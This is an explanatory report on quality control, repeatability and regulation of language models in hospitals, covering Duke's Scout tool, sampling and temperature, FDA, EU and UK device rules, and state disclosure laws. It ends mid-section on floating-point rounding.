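# Quality control, reproducibility and patient privacy when language models are used in regulated clinical care

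## How hospitals use language models, and the terms of quality control

A large language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text in response to a request. Hospitals, clinics and laboratories use these models to draft visit notes, summarise patients' records, answer messages and support decisions about care. Quality control checks whether the text is right for the patient concerned, and whether it would still be right if someone repeated the request, reworded it or ran it at another hospital. Laboratories routinely answer such questions about potassium measurements, but prose is harder to check because a difference in wording may or may not change the meaning. Two summaries can agree on every fact while sharing hardly a sentence, but adding the word "no" before "evidence of recurrence" reverses the finding.

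### From the prompt to the clinician's screen

During training, developers adjust a model's weights, which are the strengths of the connections inside a large network of simple calculating units, until the network is good at continuing text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes a first stage of training on billions or trillions of examples and a second stage that refines the result, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer. Ordinary use after training does not change the weights.

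The text that goes into the model is the prompt. Software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a marker that ends the answer. Suppose a draft note has reached "metoprolol 25 mg", and the model gives "twice" a probability of 0.7 and "once" 0.2. If the software always picks the most likely token, the note continues with "twice". If it picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, about one draft in five continues with "once", and everything after that word builds on it. The temperature setting controls how much chance affects the choice. Two runs of the same request can differ because of this chance and because of how servers carry out the arithmetic.

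Nothing in this loop checks a sentence against the patient's chart. When the model gives a correct dose, it is because the chart was in the prompt and training made the matching words likely. Much therefore depends on the software around the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which is the finished product that combines one or more models with other components.

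*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, Scout, which Duke University Health System in North Carolina built for its own clinicians. A clinician opens a patient's chart, types a task such as "summarize this admission" and may choose a period to search. The software then searches notes, laboratory results, medications, and pathology and imaging notes in several rounds. The model writes an answer with a citation for every claim, and selecting a citation opens a card with the source note or data point. The median wait is about 40 seconds.

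Retrieval means fetching documents and placing them in the prompt. In *Bridging the gap*, Workum, van de Sande and colleagues (2025) compare further training to expanding a writer's memory, and retrieval to giving the writer a library to consult. Retrieval can add a lot of text. Most Scout users had a median of 0.39 million tokens per task, far more than a typed question of a sentence or two would use. Retrieved records presumably make up much of the rest, along with the system prompt (the standing instructions that developers place before every request) and any intermediate text the model generates before its answer.

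Each of these parts can change the answer while the model stays the same. A summary of 30 days of records draws on different material from a summary of two years. Between May and July 2026, Duke replaced the option to search a patient's whole history with a two-year window. *EHRSummarizer* (2026), a published design for record summaries, tries to make the model's input more consistent. Its software retrieves a chosen set of record types through FHIR, a common standard for exchanging health data, and arranges them in a uniform package before the model receives anything. To know what produced an output, a hospital needs a configuration record, which lists everything that can change the output, including the model version, prompt, settings, retrieval index, software and hardware.

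### What hospitals use them for

In 2025, 77% of non-federal US acute care hospitals used generative AI, which is software that produces new text or images, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026). The figure is based on 2,203 hospitals' answers to an American Hospital Association survey that ran from April to October 2025. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reported that 31.5% of hospitals used generative AI built into their electronic record systems in 2024. The matching figure for 2025 is 61%, so use of these built-in tools roughly doubled in a year.

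| Use | What goes in and what comes out | Share of US hospitals, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Visit notes | A recording of the consultation becomes a draft note | 73% |
| Decision support | Patient details lead to information or suggestions about diagnosis or treatment | 54% (includes older predictive software) |
| Billing codes | The chart leads to suggested codes | 45% |
| Patient messages | Draft text for the hospital's online patient portal | 42% |
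| Discharge summaries | The record of the stay becomes a summary for the patient | 34% |
| Nursing handover | The chart becomes a short summary for the next shift | 33% |
| Chatbot for patients | A patient's question gets a direct answer | 32% |

These shares, all from Richwine and colleagues, count a hospital as a user however few of its staff use the tool. One person answered for each hospital, and 55% of those approached replied, though the researchers weighted the results to correct for nonresponse. Duke's logs give a better idea of how people use a general tool. Over 11 months, 2,635 users ran 80,465 Scout tasks. Of these, 40.4% were requests for a summary or synthesis, 15.9% were requests to find something, and 10.9% were data extraction, which turns free text into fields or tables for a registry or spreadsheet.

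Decision support differs somewhat from other uses because software intended for diagnosis, treatment or prevention may legally be a medical device and need a regulator's clearance before anyone uses it. This depends largely on the intended use, meaning the stated task, users and patients, so the same model can be a medical device when its supplier offers it for one purpose but not for another. Duke's stated purpose for Scout excludes diagnosing and recommending treatment. Still, 14.7% of tasks asked the model to evaluate something or derive a new fact from the record, and clinicians largely decide what to ask in a free-text box.

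Research in working hospitals lags well behind this uptake. *Large language models in healthcare* (Ferreira and Rosa, 2026) reviewed 78 studies published up to April 2026. Nine of them (11%) examined a model in real clinical work, while two thirds relied only on benchmarks or past records. Hospitals will often have to find out for themselves how a tool behaves on their own wards.

### Quality assurance and quality control

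Quality assurance is the system of procedures that makes good output likely and provides evidence that the output is good. Quality control means checking the output itself. Yeh and colleagues report two faults from Scout that show how assurance and control are related.

In April 2026, clinicians at Duke who were evaluating a task that drafts discharge summaries found that the model occasionally misread doses written out in prose and added them up wrongly. The drafts looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical notes could spot the error. Reviewing the drafts was quality control. Quality assurance was the requirement to evaluate the task before clinical use, which kept the faulty output out of patients' charts, and the correction that followed. Duke told the model to copy medication details word for word and never to calculate a dose, first in that task and by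 June in the system prompt for all users. If the reviewers had only corrected those drafts, the next department to write a similar task would have met the same error.

The other fault was in the software. A retrieval component could fail partway, after it had begun to return evidence. The system checked for evidence only once, at the end of that component's turn, so in principle Scout could give an answer without any evidence to support it. Duke moved the check to just before the final answer and added two tests that run before every new release. The check controls each output, and the tests assure that no later change disables it unnoticed.

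Validation is documented evidence that a system does what its intended use requires. Machine-learning developers also use the word for the stage at which they compare and tune candidate models. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) avoids that second sense in its glossary of digital health terms, and a hospital that receives a "validation score" from a supplier should find out which sense applies. A cautious hospital may begin with a shadow deployment, in which the system runs on live cases but its output does not affect care. Change control is the procedure by which staff assess, test, approve and record a change before it takes effect. Drift is an unplanned change in the system's behaviour or in the cases it receives. Much of this quality-control work uses real patient records, often after de-identification, which is the removal or replacement of details that could identify a patient.

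### Accuracy, repeatability, reproducibility and replicability

Accuracy is agreement with a reference standard. In draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices from January 2025, the FDA calls this standard "the best available representative truth". The standard for a potassium test is a better laboratory method, but for a record summary it is usually the judgement of clinicians who have read the same chart. These clinicians disagree, so the FDA recommends that manufacturers report how much they disagree.

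The same guidance defines repeatability as "the closeness of agreement of repeated measurements taken under the same conditions". Reproducibility is the closeness of agreement of repeated measurements "taken under different, pre-specified conditions". The FDA's main example is a device that measures a signal from the patient's body. Repeated measurements with the same operator and device test repeatability, and measurements with different operators and devices test reproducibility. Specifying the conditions matters because a system may give consistent answers across servers but not when the request is reworded. A claim that it is "reproducible" therefore means little without a list of the conditions that changed.

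Replicability is whether a finding about a model holds when another team or site tests it on its own data. The FDA guidance addresses this by recommending that test data generally come from different sites than the development data. It suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Other sources use these terms more loosely. Workum and colleagues, for example, ask for "consistency", by which they mean both repeatability and reproducibility.

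A hypothetical example shows how the terms differ. A patient's chart lists metoprolol, a heart drug, in 25 mg tablets, with one taken in the morning and two at night, so the daily total is 75 mg. A hospital asks two systems for that total, ten times each.

- System A answers 50 mg every time, as if the night dose were a single tablet. It is perfectly repeatable and always wrong.
- System B answers 75 mg six times, 50 mg twice and 100 mg twice. The ten answers average exactly 75 mg, so it is right on average and unrepeatable.

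The average does not help clinicians, because each sees only one answer, and four in ten would see a wrong dose. The two faults are also detected in different ways. Running system A again will never reveal its error, but comparing one answer with the chart will. A tester who checks one run of system B has a 60% chance of missing its fault, and three runs will all be correct about one time in five (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.22).

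Suppose someone rewords the request so that system A lists each dose before adding them up, and it answers 75 mg ten times out of ten. System A is repeatable under either wording but not reproducible across the two. If the hospital publishes its perfect score, and a second hospital whose notes use Latin abbreviations for doses gets worse results, the finding has failed to replicate.

Measurements on real models also suggest that accuracy and repeatability can vary independently. Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025) applied the FDA's definitions to text in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility of large language models*. They measured repeatability by running the same case, model, prompt and settings 100 times, and reproducibility by comparing five prompts that called for different styles of diagnostic reasoning. Across 518 medical exam questions, 90 rare-disease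 cases and three models, neither property correlated with diagnostic accuracy. This supports testing the properties separately, but it is a weaker guide to how current models score, because GPT-4 and the two small models tested have since been superseded.

The terms "deterministic" and "locked" are easily confused. A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input. The FDA glossary's "locked" model has that property and also "does not change with use". A language model's weights can stay frozen for a year while the same prompt produces different text from one minute to the next, so a supplier's assurance that a model is frozen doesn't establish that its outputs are repeatable.

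### Hosted and self-hosted models

A hosted model runs on a supplier's servers. The hospital's software sends the prompt and receives the generated text over a network, through an application programming interface (API). A self-hosted model runs on machines that the hospital controls. That usually requires a model whose developer lets others download the weights, and many of the best-known developers keep their weights private.

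Workum and colleagues think hospitals should ideally run models locally or on their own secure cloud servers, so that patient data stay within the hospital's digital infrastructure. They concede that cost and equipment often rule this out, and that models a hospital can run itself may perform worse than proprietary ones. The claim about performance dates from January 2025, so a hospital would need to check it against current models for its own task. For hosted models, they consider encryption and a strict contract essential, so that the supplier neither keeps the data nor trains on them.

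Many arrangements that look like self-hosting still run the model on a supplier's machines. For example, Shyr and colleagues sent their rare-disease cases to a secure instance of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service that their institution had approved, with much stronger protections than a public chatbot. The term "self-developed" is also misleading. Among hospitals that used generative AI in 2025, 29% reported self-developed tools, but Richwine and colleagues think these are mostly modified commercial models, for instance with the hospital's own prompts. In the same group, 85% had tools from third-party developers, and 61% had tools from the company that supplies their record system.

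The practical difference for quality control is who can see and change the system's parts. A hospital that hosts its own model can keep a copy of the weights, leave the software and hardware unchanged, and rerun last year's request on last year's set-up. A hospital that uses a supplier's hosted model depends on the supplier to report a new version or a change in the servers, and only the supplier can fill in some lines of the hospital's configuration record.

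## Which rules apply, and whom they bind

Whether a software function is a medical device depends largely on its intended use, so a hospital has to start by writing down the task, the users and the patients. If the function is a device, the supplier needs evidence, and often clearance, before selling it for that use. If it isn't, device law doesn't apply, but privacy law, professional duties and some state laws still do, because they are tied to the patient's data and the clinician's licence.

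Three uses of a single model, with the same weights, show how much the applicable rules can differ. A note drafter turns the recording of a consultation into a draft for the clinician to sign. A record summariser takes the chart of a patient with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and summarises the information relevant to choosing a blood thinner. A patient adviser answers someone at home who asks whether to change an insulin dose.

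### Where US law draws the device line

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took several kinds of software function out of the US definition of a medical device. One of them is decision support for health professionals, provided that the function meets four criteria. The agency's current reading of them is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on 6 January 2026 and reissued on 29 January. The guidance isn't binding, but the criteria are in the statute, and a function has to meet all of them:

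1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a monitoring system.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as the patient's diagnoses and test results or published guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

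The limits on inputs are fairly easy to apply. A model may work from a radiologist's written report, but a function that analyses the scan itself is a device. A single glucose result is medical information, whereas the FDA treats the readings of a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. Many models accept images as well as text, so a hospital that lets clinicians attach a scan to a prompt may turn its tool into a device without changing anything else.

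A language model's output is harder to review independently. The FDA recommends a plain-language description of how the developers built and validated the algorithm and what data they relied on, and it recommends that the output flag missing or unexpected inputs. A supplier that builds on another company's general-purpose model often can't describe the training data, because the model's developer hasn't disclosed it. The FDA accepts other approaches if the clinician can still review the basis for the output. Citations to the chart, like those in Duke's Scout tool, help the clinician do this, but a clinician who checks only the citations won't discover an allergy that the model left out.

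Software is also more likely to be regulated as a device if it informs urgent decisions. The FDA does not accept that a clinician can independently review a recommendation for a critical, time-sensitive decision. The clinician is unlikely to have time, and people in a hurry rely more on automated suggestions, a tendency called automation bias. The FDA does not plan to enforce device rules against software that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from data such as blood pressure and smoking. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA oversees it.

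The 2026 version also changed how the FDA treats software that gives a single answer. The FDA does not consider a specific diagnostic or treatment output a "recommendation", so the function fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the function meets the other criteria, the agency now intends not to enforce device requirements. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* describes this as a relaxed reading of the criterion. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* says more narrowly that the software still fails and the agency is choosing not to regulate it. FDA staff said the same at a town hall in March, transcribed in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). The distinction matters to a hospital signing a five-year contract, because an agency can drop a non-enforcement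 policy much more easily than Congress can amend a statute.

### The three uses under US rules

Software that drafts clinical notes is usually the easy case. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out that clinical documentation may fall outside the FDA's jurisdiction. The case becomes harder if the draft contains an assessment or plan that the clinician never voiced. A draft that adds "consider stopping metoprolol" recommends treatment, and somebody then has to check that function against the four criteria.

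The record summariser can also fall outside the definition of a device. The FDA counts patient summaries among the outputs that meet the recommendation criterion, and one of its examples is a prioritised list of treatment options for atrial fibrillation. The clinician still needs time to check the output and must be able to see what it is based on.

Whether the FDA intends to enforce device rules also depends on where the software's information comes from. In another FDA example, software turns a radiologist's findings into a draft summary with one diagnostic recommendation taken from clinical guidelines, and the agency doesn't intend to enforce those rules. It does intend to oversee the same software if nobody can verify that the recommendation comes from well-understood and accepted sources. A language model can draw a recommendation from a guideline in its prompt or from its training text,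 and the output may look identical. A supplier that wants to avoid FDA oversight therefore has good reason to tie recommendations to named, dated sources.

Disclaiming a diagnostic purpose does not by itself settle which rules apply. Hall Render, a health-care law firm, advises companies to consider realistic outputs and user interactions as well as their intended-use statements. Some clinicians at Duke, for example, asked Scout for evaluations.

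The patient adviser is a device by default because the exemption covers only software for health professionals. Software that gives treatment recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the device definition even if it explains those recommendations well. According to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), some low-risk products are not subject to enforcement under other FDA policies, such as the one on general wellness products, which the agency also revised in January 2026. Insulin advice falls well outside the general wellness category.

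UpDoc, which its maker describes as the first FDA-cleared software with a patient-facing language model, has a narrow use. The FDA cleared the app as substantially equivalent to a device already on the market (*510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*). It is available only by prescription, for adults with type 2 diabetes. A clinician sets the insulin type, the starting and maximum doses, the adjustment algorithm and the glucose targets. Patients report their readings by voice or text and receive instructions computed from that plan.

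Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* reports that in the cleared product, the language model handles the conversation and a locked, deterministic algorithm calculates the dose. The FDA's summary does not mention a language model. It lists no clinical studies and relies on software documentation and usability tests with patients and clinicians. The clearance is therefore weak evidence of how the FDA would treat a model that chose the dose itself.

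### What the FDA is considering for generative devices

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions for the public. The paper binds neither suppliers nor hospitals. The FDA writes that it "does not represent draft or final guidance", proposes no change of policy, and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. The law firm Covington writes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could take months or years, noting that the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices led to key guidance only years later.

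The paper concerns functions that are already devices, and Covington complains that it therefore doesn't help developers decide whether a function is a device at all. The paper starts from a practical problem with testing. Device testing has usually relied on a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but the FDA thinks the range of both may be too large for this when a user can type anything.

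The proposal has two parts, a way to rate risk and a way to gather evidence in proportion to it. The risk scheme is a grid. One axis is how far the software acts by itself, in four steps:

- It gives information without directing anyone, as with a cardiovascular risk score.
- It directs an action, as when it tells a patient to seek emergency care.
- It takes an action under a clinician's supervision.
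- It acts autonomously.

The other axis is how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. The most detailed account of the FDA's examples is *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance and has lobbied for parts of the scheme. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low on the grid. Advice on adjusting insulin, or on whether chest pain needs an emergency department, ranks high even though the software only produces text. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection ranks below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

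*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid with ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. Greater autonomy raises the probability because fewer people can catch an error before it reaches the patient. Suppose a model gives a wrong dose in 2% of answers and a supervising clinician catches nine in ten of these errors. Wrong doses then reach patients in 2% × 10% = 0.2% of cases. Without the clinician, the same model's wrong doses reach patients in 2% of cases, ten times as often.

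A tool's position on the grid can change during use, since a chat that begins with general information may end in instructions. The FDA regards directiveness as a continuum and notes that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make a directive answer less directive. The agency also asks whether patient-facing tools carry more risk because patients are less able to judge an output, and whether tools for generalists differ from those for specialists. For software that tells people when to seek care, it wants to count advice that is too cautious as well as advice that is not cautious enough, since sending everyone to the emergency department also does harm.

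The summariser would probably rank low on the activity axis and fairly high on the consequence axis. The insulin adviser would rank high on the consequence axis and at least one step further along in activity. A supplier's obligations at each position are still unclear. Covington notes that the FDA has not said what scrutiny each region of the grid would bring, or how the grid maps onto the existing device classes, which run from I (low risk) to III (high risk).

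The FDA's approach to evidence borrows from the way medicine trains and licenses clinicians. Examiners test a sample of core competencies rather than every case a doctor might meet, and supervisors then watch the doctor at work. The equivalent for software would be benchmarking (large-scale testing outside clinical care), followed by clinical confirmation.

Innolitics lists ten benchmark elements in four groups. The safety group covers recognising emergencies, staying within scope when users push against it, and admitting uncertainty. Clinical proficiency covers medical knowledge, gathering information, calculation and communication. The calculation element includes unit conversions and doses adjusted for weight or kidney function, which are similar to the dose arithmetic that Scout got wrong. Generalisability covers performance in different patient groups and on repeated runs, paraphrased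 questions and reordered inputs, so the premarket test would include repeatability and reproducibility. The last group, for software that carries out tasks in several steps, covers planning, noticing tool errors and stopping for human approval before irreversible actions. Developers would set the scoring and pass marks in advance, and the judges, including any that are language models, would be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer.

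Benchmarks can miss what happens in a clinic, so the FDA lists five ways to confirm the results, in rising order of rigour and exposure of patients:

1. Run the device on real past cases.
2. Run it in shadow deployment.
3. Have trained actors play patients.
4. Have clinicians judge its output on real cases.
5. Run a prospective clinical study.

Not every device would need the last. Where a question has no single correct answer, the standard might be a clinician panel's consensus or a median clinician's performance. The FDA acknowledges that traditional effectiveness endpoints may not suit such studies and asks how large the studies should be.

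All of this would apply to the finished product. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA would evaluate the device as users receive it, "and not the foundation model standing alone". (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others build on.) A supplier's claim that its underlying model passed a licensing exam would count for little, since the exam didn't include the supplier's prompt, retrieval software or screen. Likewise, if hospital staff rewrite the prompt, the device they use is no longer quite the one that anybody tested. The agency also raises three other ideas: change plans, confidential files in which model developers could describe their models to the FDA, and accepting less certainty before release in exchange for more monitoring afterward.

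Lenz doubts that the new vocabulary helps, because benchmarking and clinical confirmation "essentially describe verification and validation", which device makers already do. Her more substantial objection is that pass marks should follow from a specification of what the device must do, and the paper does not discuss how to write one for software with open-ended output. This gap matters because a hospital that evaluates a summariser faces the same difficulty when specifying what a summary must contain.

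### The responses to the FDA

The comment period closed on 19 October, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments. Respondents included patients, providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

The most detailed business response is the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, whose members include device makers, model developers and health systems, supports using two axes but objects that manufacturers and reviewers have no consistent basis for placing a device on either. It asks for objective criteria with worked examples. It also fears that a grid with rigid boundaries would lead companies to design around the boundaries instead of around risk, and wants the grid to inform what evidence is expected without becoming a separate classification system.

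The Chamber also rejects "competency" as a measure because the word implies a general, human-like ability. It favors testing whether a device performs specified clinical tasks safely and where it fails, which is closer to what a hospital needs to know before buying. It asks the FDA not to presume that patient-facing tools are riskier, since a tool that prepares a patient for the next appointment is very different from one that recommends an immediate change of medication.

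Clinicians' groups focused on who should be responsible for generative AI medical devices. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want technology companies to answer for the devices' safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The telemedicine group ATA Action also asked for manufacturer accountability, and for joint federal and state "sandboxes", which are supervised settings for trying out new products, according to Pennic (2026) in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*. The American Medical Association calls for risk-based oversight in *AMA outlines path forward for FDA oversight of genAI in medicine*.

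These positions conflict over how much human review should count. The Chamber wants a device's consequence rating to take account of any qualified person who reviews the output before it reaches the patient. If a clinician's review lowers the rating, the manufacturer needs less evidence, and safety depends more on the clinician catching errors. Provider groups could then find that the more faithfully their members check outputs, the more responsibility for safety they carry.

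Patients' interests are less visible in the debate. In *The FDA Is Asking the Public How to Regulate AI Medical Devices*, a newsletter article, the neuroscientist and autism advocate Ruttenberg (2026) objects that the FDA doesn't mention neurodivergent users. According to Innolitics' summary, the benchmark element on patient groups covers demographics, dialects, accents and literacy. The omission seems important for a conversational tool, because people who communicate differently may get different answers.

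### The European Union

EU law has no counterpart to the US exemption for decision support that a clinician can review. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, prediction, monitoring or treatment. Software that only stores, transmits or searches records is not covered.

Rule 11 of the regulation classifies decision software by the harm that a decision based on its output could cause. The software is in class IIa by default, class IIb if the decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess any device in class IIa or above before it goes on sale.

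A note drafter that only transcribes and formats what people said is probably not a device. The record summariser probably is a device if its supplier offers it for choosing a blood thinner. Because a wrong choice can lead to a stroke or a fatal bleed, the supplier would struggle to defend a classification as low as class IIa. So a tool that needs no clearance in the United States could need a notified body's certificate in the EU. The insulin adviser is a device in both places.

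Devices that a health institution makes and uses itself are exempt from many of the regulation's requirements, but only if the institution does not transfer them to another legal entity, works under a quality management system, and justifies why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. The last condition becomes harder to satisfy as more commercial products are released.

The AI Act adds a second layer. An AI system that is a medical device and needs a notified body counts as "high-risk" under the Act. The provider then has to meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation and human oversight. The hospital, as "deployer", has duties of its own:

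- It must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to competent people.
- It must make sure that the input data it controls suit the purpose.
- It must monitor the system and tell the provider about risks.
- It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

A hospital that gives a general tool a high-risk purpose legally becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. An intranet page inviting doctors to use a general chatbot for treatment decisions could raise the question of whether the hospital has done this.

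The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its rule on staff AI literacy took effect on 2 February 2025. Under the adopted text, the high-risk duties for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, begin on 2 August 2027, a year after most of the Act's other rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to August 2028, and in December it proposed changes to the device regulations that would loosen their link to the Act. Because legislators were still working on amendments in 2026, a hospital should check the date in the current consolidated text.

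Drug manufacturing has its own rules, including the EU's draft Annex 22 on AI and US requirements for software validation and electronic records.

### The United Kingdom

Great Britain regulates devices under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU directives, while Northern Ireland follows the current EU regulation. The 2002 regulations put much software in class I, where the manufacturer declares conformity itself and registers with the regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). A summariser could therefore be class I in Great Britain and class IIa or higher in Northern Ireland. The MHRA has said it intends to move more software into higher classes. Great Britain also accepts devices with the EU's CE mark under transitional rules.

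UK practice is stricter about note drafters. In April 2025 guidance on AI scribes, NHS England said that plain transcription, which a qualified user can easily verify, is probably not a medical device, but that summarising with generative AI probably is. Most note drafters summarise, so the use that raises the fewest regulatory problems in the United States probably has to meet medical device requirements in the English health service.

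Two clinical safety standards also apply in the NHS in England, whether or not the software is a medical device. DCB0129 binds the manufacturer, and DCB0160 binds the organisation that deploys the system. The deploying organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log and write a safety case before going live. It can't rely on the supplier's safety case instead, because the supplier doesn't know the local staffing, workflow or record system. NHS buyers also use the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, which cover clinical safety, data protection, security, interoperability and usability.

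### Supplier, hospital and clinician

Device law mainly binds the company whose name is on the product. Under FDA rules, the sponsor must show that its device is safe and effective, even if someone else developed the language model inside it. Hall Render suggests that sponsors write audit rights, fixed model versions and notice of updates into their contracts with model developers. A hospital can ask its supplier for the same terms, and it needs them more when the tool isn't a device, because no regulator will have examined the product first.

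The hospital is responsible for how it chooses and uses the tool. Hall Render's list for organisations that deploy generative AI includes vendor selection, local validation, review of outputs, training and incident reporting. Some duties are already law. If a device may have caused or contributed to a death, a US hospital must report it to both the FDA and the manufacturer. It must report serious injuries to the manufacturer. A federal anti-discrimination rule also requires providers that receive federal funds to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. This rule also covers tools that are not devices.

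Clinicians remain responsible for their decisions and for the notes they sign. The exemption of decision support tools from device regulation depends on clinicians using their own judgement, so a clinician who accepts summaries without reading them removes the safeguard that the exemption relies on. Tools that advise patients without a clinician raise a further problem, because states generally allow only licensed people to practise medicine. McGuireWoods, a law firm, lists practice-of-medicine concerns among the matters that organisations deploying clinical AI must address.

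### Accreditation bodies and US states

Accreditors have so far asked for governance rather than particular test results. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group, published joint guidance on responsible use. Its seven elements are governance policies, privacy and transparency, data security, continuing quality monitoring, voluntary reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital can't lose its accreditation for ignoring it. It is still a reasonable guide to what surveyors may ask, and a lawyer could cite it after an injury as evidence of what counts as good practice.

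State laws are more specific, and they often depend on whether a clinician has read the text. California requires health facilities and practices that send patients clinical messages written by generative AI to include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. This exemption gives hospitals a reason to have staff check drafts, but the law doesn't define a review, so a provider who glances at a draft and clicks "send" might argue that they have reviewed it. Another California law bars AI products from implying that a licensed professional is giving the advice.

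Texas requires disclosure even where a clinician is involved. Since September 2025, practitioners there who use AI for diagnosis have had to review the records it creates and tell patients that they use it. A broader Texas law has required disclosure of AI in health care services since January 2026. In Illinois, licensed therapists may use AI for administrative and supporting work, but it may not make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients. A health system that works in several states therefore needs to consider the patient's location when it determines which rules apply.

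### General and clinical use of the same model

| | General use | Regulated clinical use |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The user decides, task by task | A written intended use names the task, users and patients |
| Device law | Usually irrelevant if the supplier makes no medical claim | Depends on function and country; a summariser may be exempt in the US and class IIa or higher in the EU |
| Evidence before use | The developer's tests of the model | Tests of the finished system for its intended use, with clearance or a notified body's certificate for many devices |
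| Checking outputs | At the user's discretion | A clinician reviews drafts and remains responsible for decisions |
| Telling people | General rules on disclosing AI | Added duties to patients in states such as California and Texas |
| Updates | The supplier releases them when it chooses | The manufacturer or hospital assesses a change before it takes effect |
| Harm | The user may complain to the supplier | Manufacturers and hospitals have legal duties to report serious device incidents |
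| Personal data | The supplier's terms and general privacy law | Health privacy law and a contract with the supplier |

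## Why the same request can get different answers

A certificate or test report describes how a system behaved during testing, but a language model may later answer the same request differently. The causes include random sampling, the way servers do arithmetic, their hardware and software, and the steps that prepare the text before the model receives it. Suppliers' updates to a hosted model are a separate cause, which change control is meant to address.

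### Sampling and temperature

The model gives every possible next token a score, which can be any number. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. In the earlier example of a draft note that has reached "metoprolol 25 mg", suppose only three tokens could come next, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so "twice" has a probability of 7.39 / 11.11, or 66.5%.

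| Next token | Score | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "twice" | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% | 99.995% |
| "once" | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% | 0.005% |
| "three" | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% | below 0.001% |

At T = 1, two runs pick the same token only about half the time (0.665² + 0.245² + 0.090² ≈ 0.51). A low temperature helps a lot here because the scores are far apart. But if "twice" scored 2.00 and "once" 1.95, the model would still pick "once" 38% of the time at T = 0.1.

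At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software instead takes the token with the highest score. This is called greedy decoding, and it removes chance from the choice. Fixing the seed, the number from which a computer generates its "random" choices, also makes the choice repeatable. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes a mode of SGLang, an open-source program for running models on servers, in which each request can carry its own seed, so that sampling repeats even at temperatures above zero.

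Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent the same prompts 20 or 30 times each to a small hosted model, GPT-4o mini, and a small self-hosted one, Llama 3.1 8B. At a temperature of 0.7, nearly every run of either model produced a new text. At temperature zero, the hosted model still produced roughly five to seven versions per prompt and the self-hosted one two or three. Both models are old by now, so the exact figures matter less than the failure of temperature zero to reduce either model's output to one version.

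### Rounding

Computers store the numbers inside a model in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an influential analysis from September 2025, illustrates the consequence with two sums that ought to be equal. Here 1e20 means a 1 followed by twenty zeros:

- (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0
- 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

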